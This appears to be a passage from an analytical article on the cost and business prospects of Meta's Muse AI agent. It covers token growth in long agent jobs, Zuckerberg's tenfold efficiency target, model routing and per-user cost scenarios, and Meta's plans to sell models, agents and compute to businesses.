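A chatbot can often answer with one run of its model, whereas an agent rereads the whole job so far before every action. Suppose each action in the broadband job adds 2,000 tokens of web pages and notes to the record. The model reads 2,000 tokens for the first action, 4,000 for the second and 80,000 for the fortieth. Over 40 actions, that adds up to:

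2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1.64 million tokens

A job of 80 actions would take almost 6.5 million input tokens, so doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples the input. Meta can avoid some of this work by storing what the model has already processed, so it charges developers one twenty-fifth as much for reused input as for new input to Ember, its small model. Even with that discount, the 40-action job would cost a developer about 2 cents at Ember's prices if the model wrote 400 tokens at each step. A chatbot question with 1,000 tokens of input and a 400-token answer would cost about 0.03 cents, roughly one-seventieth as much.

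Muse also works when nobody has asked it for anything. In a September interview, Zuckerberg described a "heartbeat" that regularly wakes each agent to check its user's goals and move unfinished tasks along, according to 华尔街见闻. The agent may write code in the background to do this. If Muse woke once an hour and used 20,000 tokens each time, it would use about 14 million tokens a month. At Ember's prices, that might cost 18 cents a month for each user, or about $2.2 billion a year for a billion people. Meta could wake the agents of inactive users less often, but an agent that has stopped checking is less likely to win its user back.

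Each Muse user's virtual machine adds to the cost. It takes up storage all the time and memory whenever the agent is working, whereas a chatbot company needs to keep little more than the text of the conversation when somebody closes the chatbot. Sentinel, which checks what Muse sends out, also needs computing power.

### The tenfold target

Bell quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is "entering a new phase" with Muse. According to Eastmoney's translation of the call, Meta's aims in this phase are more users, more revenue and lower computing costs. Zuckerberg expects Muse to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. Meta is building up enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion users. He said Muse could make a profit once its revenue had grown, and could be highly profitable within some years if efficiency kept improving quickly, which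 he thought very likely.

A tenfold gain means cutting the cost of the same work by 90%. The closest thing to a measured saving comes from Meta's offline tests, in which the cost of analysing a post fell by more than 80%, according to EconoTimes. That is a gain of at least fivefold, so Meta would need to double it to reach the target. But a model can analyse a post in one pass, without the risk of getting stuck partway through, for example on a login page.

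The prices of Meta's own models suggest that much larger savings are possible on some work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Muse Wonder costs about 50 times as much per task as Muse Ember ($6.95 against $0.14), though Ember matches it on some knowledge work. But Wonder was clearly better on the index as a whole, so Meta couldn't replace it with Ember everywhere. The free version of Muse also launched on a version of Muse Spark 1.3, a cheaper model than Wonder, so Meta can't count the full 50-fold difference as a saving on the agent.

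People outside Meta will be able to check the target only if the company publishes the cost for both October 2026 and October 2027. It should also publish the cost per completed job, because a model that uses half as many tokens per attempt but needs twice as many attempts saves nothing.

### How Meta could cut the cost

Using smaller models is probably the quickest way to lower the cost of running Muse. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would use distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate examples produced by a large one. The small model can't do everything the large one can, but it may learn enough for tasks such as comparing broadband prices. In July, he said Meta wanted to serve "the vast majority of prompts from simpler and more efficient models" and keep the advanced ones for hard problems, according to the transcript of Meta's second-quarter call.

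The saving depends heavily on how many jobs still need the large model. Using the two test prices above:

| Share of jobs on Wonder | Share on Ember | Average cost per job | Saving compared with Wonder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $6.95 | None |
| 20% | 80% | $1.50 | 4.6 times |
| 10% | 90% | $0.82 | 8.5 times |
| 5% | 95% | $0.48 | 14 times |

Even if Ember cost nothing, sending one job in ten to Wonder would still cost a tenth as much as sending every job there. Meta therefore has to get good at recognising easy jobs. If it sends a hard job to the small model, it may pay for a failed attempt and then for a second one on the large model.

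Better software can reduce the number of actions in a job. If the broadband provider let Muse look up prices directly, the agent might need ten actions instead of the 40 it needs on a website built for people. With 2,000 tokens added at each step, it would read 110,000 tokens, about a fifteenth as many as before. This gives Meta another reason to back an open protocol for agents, since every business that adopts one makes Muse cheaper to run as well as more useful.

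The chips Meta designs itself will probably save the least money in the first year. Susan Li told analysts in July that they would give the company flexibility and a stronger position with suppliers. But a new chip only lowers the cost of work that runs on it, and Meta will keep using the servers it bought in 2026 for years to come.

These savings multiply. If smaller models cut Muse's running cost to a quarter, software halved what remained and chips took off another fifth, the total reduction would be tenfold. None of those steps looks impossible, so the target is plausible for ordinary errands. It is much less plausible for long jobs with many unfamiliar websites, where the agent most needs a strong model and has the fewest shortcuts.

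### What a billion users would cost

Meta hasn't disclosed what Muse costs to run, so any calculation has to start with an invented figure. If the average user, counting people who have set up Muse but rarely use it, costs Meta $20 a month, that is $240 a year. The first 10 million users would cost $2.4 billion a year, which Meta can afford. A billion users would cost $240 billion a year, nearly as much as Meta's entire annual revenue at the third quarter's pace.

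A tenfold gain would reduce the cost to $24 per user, or $24 billion a year for a billion users. The answer depends on the invented starting cost:

| Invented cost per user per month | Cost per user per year | After a tenfold gain | For a billion users after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $60 | $6 | $6 billion a year |
| $20 | $240 | $24 | $24 billion a year |
| $50 | $600 | $60 | $60 billion a year |

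In the middle case, Meta would need $2 per user per month, or $24 a year, to break even. If 5% of users subscribed, mostly to the $20 plan, subscriptions would bring in about $22 per user per year, which is almost enough. Without any subscribers, a 5% commission would cover the cost if the average user bought $480 of goods and services a year through Muse. That is between two and three purchases of the size Meta has reported. Without the tenfold gain, the average user would have to buy $4,800 worth a year.

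Meta could therefore cover its costs long before Muse earned the several hundred dollars per user that Zuckerberg predicts. But the $24 cost per user would be about the same everywhere, because a server costs much the same to run wherever the user lives, while revenue would vary widely. If people in poorer countries subscribed much less often, subscriptions might bring in only about $9.50 per user. Commissions would have to supply the other $14.50. At a 5% commission, the average user would have to make $290 of purchases a year, despite being much poorer than today's average user.

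Meta would also need ten times as much computing capacity for Muse to serve a billion users, even after a tenfold gain in efficiency, because that is 100 times as many users as in October.

### If people ask for more

These estimates assume that people give Muse as much work as they do now, but they will probably give it more once it becomes cheaper and better. If each person gave it three times as much, the cost after the tenfold gain would be $72 per user a year, or $72 billion for a billion users. If they gave it ten times as much, the cost would return to $240 per user.

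Zuckerberg's martial arts coaching, for which Muse writes code to process video, is the kind of use that could do this. He said on Cheeky Pint that he keeps telling it to work faster. Few people film their training today, but many more might ask Muse about what they see if they wore glasses that could send it video all day. Video takes far more computing than a text message.

Extra use helps Meta if it brings extra revenue. Someone who has Muse do three times as much shopping may generate three times as much commission, but nightly coaching generates none. Meta can limit how much free users cost through their weekly allowance. If it kept the allowance fixed while each token became cheaper, the maximum cost per free user would fall. But Meta could come under pressure to raise the allowance if Google or OpenAI offered more.

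### Training as a fixed cost

Zuckerberg also told analysts that because training is a large fixed cost, a company with a leading model should sell as much high-margin inference as it can. A training run costs the same whether 10 million or a billion people use the result. A hypothetical $5 billion run would cost $500 per user with 10 million users, or $5 per user with a billion. Any profit from selling the same model to developers or companies would reduce the amount Meta has to recover through Muse.

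Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analysts' note on third-quarter 2025 results, supports Meta having its own models. It concludes that paying to run another company's model at Meta's scale would not be economically feasible and would cut deeply into profit margins. Meta would pay a fee for every use of a rented model, so the cost would rise with each new user. With its own model, Meta pays for the training once and then only for the computers and electricity. Meta still pays for outside companies' AI, however, and in both the second and third quarters of 2026, Li listed this cost among the reasons for Meta's higher expenses.

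The argument has two weaknesses. First, a model doesn't stay competitive for long, so Meta has to pay the fixed cost again. Meta released Wonder six months after the first Muse Spark and was already working on a larger model in October. Second, inference takes up servers, which Meta doesn't have enough of. Li said in July that even the existing apps could profitably use more computing power than Meta could supply. As long as that is true, selling a model to a developer means giving up whatever the same servers would have earned from advertising or from letting more people use Muse.

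Meta has five ways to sell its models and computers to businesses:

| Business | How customers pay | What Meta has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| API for developers | By the token; Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens | "Encouraged by the initial results" in July, with no sales figure |
| Muse Code | Monthly subscription | Subscribers get Muse Wonder Full |
| Meta Enterprise Platform | Subscriptions for companies that use Muse at work | Started in September 2026 |
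| Business agents | Subscriptions, charges by volume and, increasingly, payment for results | More than a million businesses a week in July |
| Computing capacity | Rent | Many offers by July, at well above Meta's cost |

### The API and Muse Code

An API lets one company's software use another's. Through Meta's API, developers send text or images to a Muse model and pay for the tokens. Meta opened the API in July with Muse Spark 1.1, and Li called the price "competitive". Meta also offered the model to American developers on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through a single connection. Meta added Muse Wonder to the API in October, according to its launch post.

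OpenRouter lets Meta reach developers who would never have signed up with it directly. They can easily leave, which makes it hard for Meta to charge more than a rival with a similar model. Ember's low price should attract customers, but Meta would have to process about 214 trillion tokens a day to take in $1 billion a year from it, assuming a mix of new, reused and written tokens that an agent might use. 15 million free Muse users could request that much if they all used their full allowance. The $1 billion would be about 0.4% of Meta's revenue.

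Meta also gives some models away, including Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg argued in July that open models don't undermine the API because somebody still has to run them, and a company that runs them efficiently has an advantage. He is right that most businesses will not want to manage their own servers, but they could buy access from another cloud company instead of Meta, since any cloud company can download the open models and sell access to them.

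Muse Code has a clearer appeal, since programmers already pay for such tools. Meta was building coding and productivity tools for its own staff and decided it might as well sell them. Its engineers are demanding users, and their complaints can help improve the product. But they are also an unusual group, so a tool that fits Meta's way of working may suit a bank or a hospital less well.

### Companies as customers

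Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform on 28 September to help businesses use AI to grow. Chirantan "CJ" Desai, then chief executive of the database company MongoDB, agreed to run it. Dina (2026), in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*, reports that the platform will sell Muse and Meta's other AI tools, and that MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27% that day, apparently because investors valued Desai. Meta has little experience of the work he will run, because large companies expect a supplier to connect its product to their systems, answer their lawyers' questions and send people when something breaks.

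Business agents are much closer to what Meta already does. A business agent answers customers for a company on WhatsApp or Messenger, whereas Muse works for the customer. By July, more than a million businesses were using these agents every week. In the transcript of Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg calls WhatsApp "an increasingly important platform for agents". He eventually wants a "business-in-a-box" that can help someone start and run a whole company.

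Li's example was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Its agent handles the whole booking, from choosing a car to paying, and a returning customer can finish in as few as three messages. Over one month, Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier, and the agent handled 85% of conversations without a person. That could save Movida a lot of staff time. The increase in bookings is harder to credit to the agent, because prices, demand and advertising may have changed over the year, and some customers may have moved from the website to WhatsApp. If Movida had sent a random half of its customers to the agent and the rest to its staff, it could have compared how many in each group rented a car.

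Zuckerberg wants businesses to pay for these agents when they get results, much as they pay for advertisements. A small shop might refuse to spend $50 a month on software that may not work, but agree to pay for each completed sale. If the million businesses paid an average of $50 a month, a figure invented for illustration, they would bring in $600 million a year. To reach $10 billion, Meta would need about 17 million businesses paying that much, fewer than one in ten of the hundreds of millions of small businesses that Zuckerberg says use its platforms. Of the five businesses, this one has the best chance of becoming large, since Meta already has the business customers and a messaging service where people contact them.

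### Renting out the computers

Meta could also rent out its servers without providing a model. In July, Zuckerberg spoke of "potentially selling compute directly", but he preferred to sell the use of models because he expected a much higher margin.

In an invented example, a server costs Meta $2 an hour, and another company would rent it for $3. Running a Muse model on it could bring in $6 an hour if customers kept it busy, so Meta would make a profit of $4 an hour from the model, compared with $1 from renting. But a tenant pays whether or not it uses the server, while developers pay only for the tokens they request. If customers used the server less than half the time, Meta would make more by renting it out. Renting is therefore a sensible fallback for a company with more computing capacity than its customers use.

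That isn't Meta's position yet. On a call in July, Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while receiving offers for its own. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that selling all of it for a quick profit would be foolish. Meta was still adding capacity, and the day before the call it had announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. In the meantime, renting out servers leaves Meta with fewer to bring Muse to other countries.

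### A late start

Anthropic and OpenAI were selling to businesses long before Meta tried to. In July, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the business market Meta could reach with its existing sales force. Zuckerberg answered that business agents were a natural extension of advertising, but that serving companies beyond marketing, with productivity tools and other services, would be "somewhat of a new muscle".

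Being late matters less for the API, where a developer may be able to change models in an afternoon. It matters more in large companies, which take months to approve a supplier and train their staff, and then have little reason to repeat the work for a model that is slightly better or cheaper. Meta's models are also behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index, so Meta has to compete mainly on price. A retailer or media company may also hesitate to give its internal documents to a business that sells advertising. Zuckerberg made a similar point when he said companies like open models because they want to know that their data is safe and "that they're not sending it to competitors".

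He has not promised that any particular business will succeed. On the October call, he said their growth was hard to predict, but with so many uses for the models, at least some would probably do better than expected. If the five businesses were independent and each had a 30% chance of becoming large, the chance that at least one would is about 83%. But four of them (the API, Muse Code, the Enterprise Platform and the business agents) depend on Meta's models, so a disappointing next model would hurt them all at once, along with Muse. The fifth, renting out servers, pays well only while computers are scarce.
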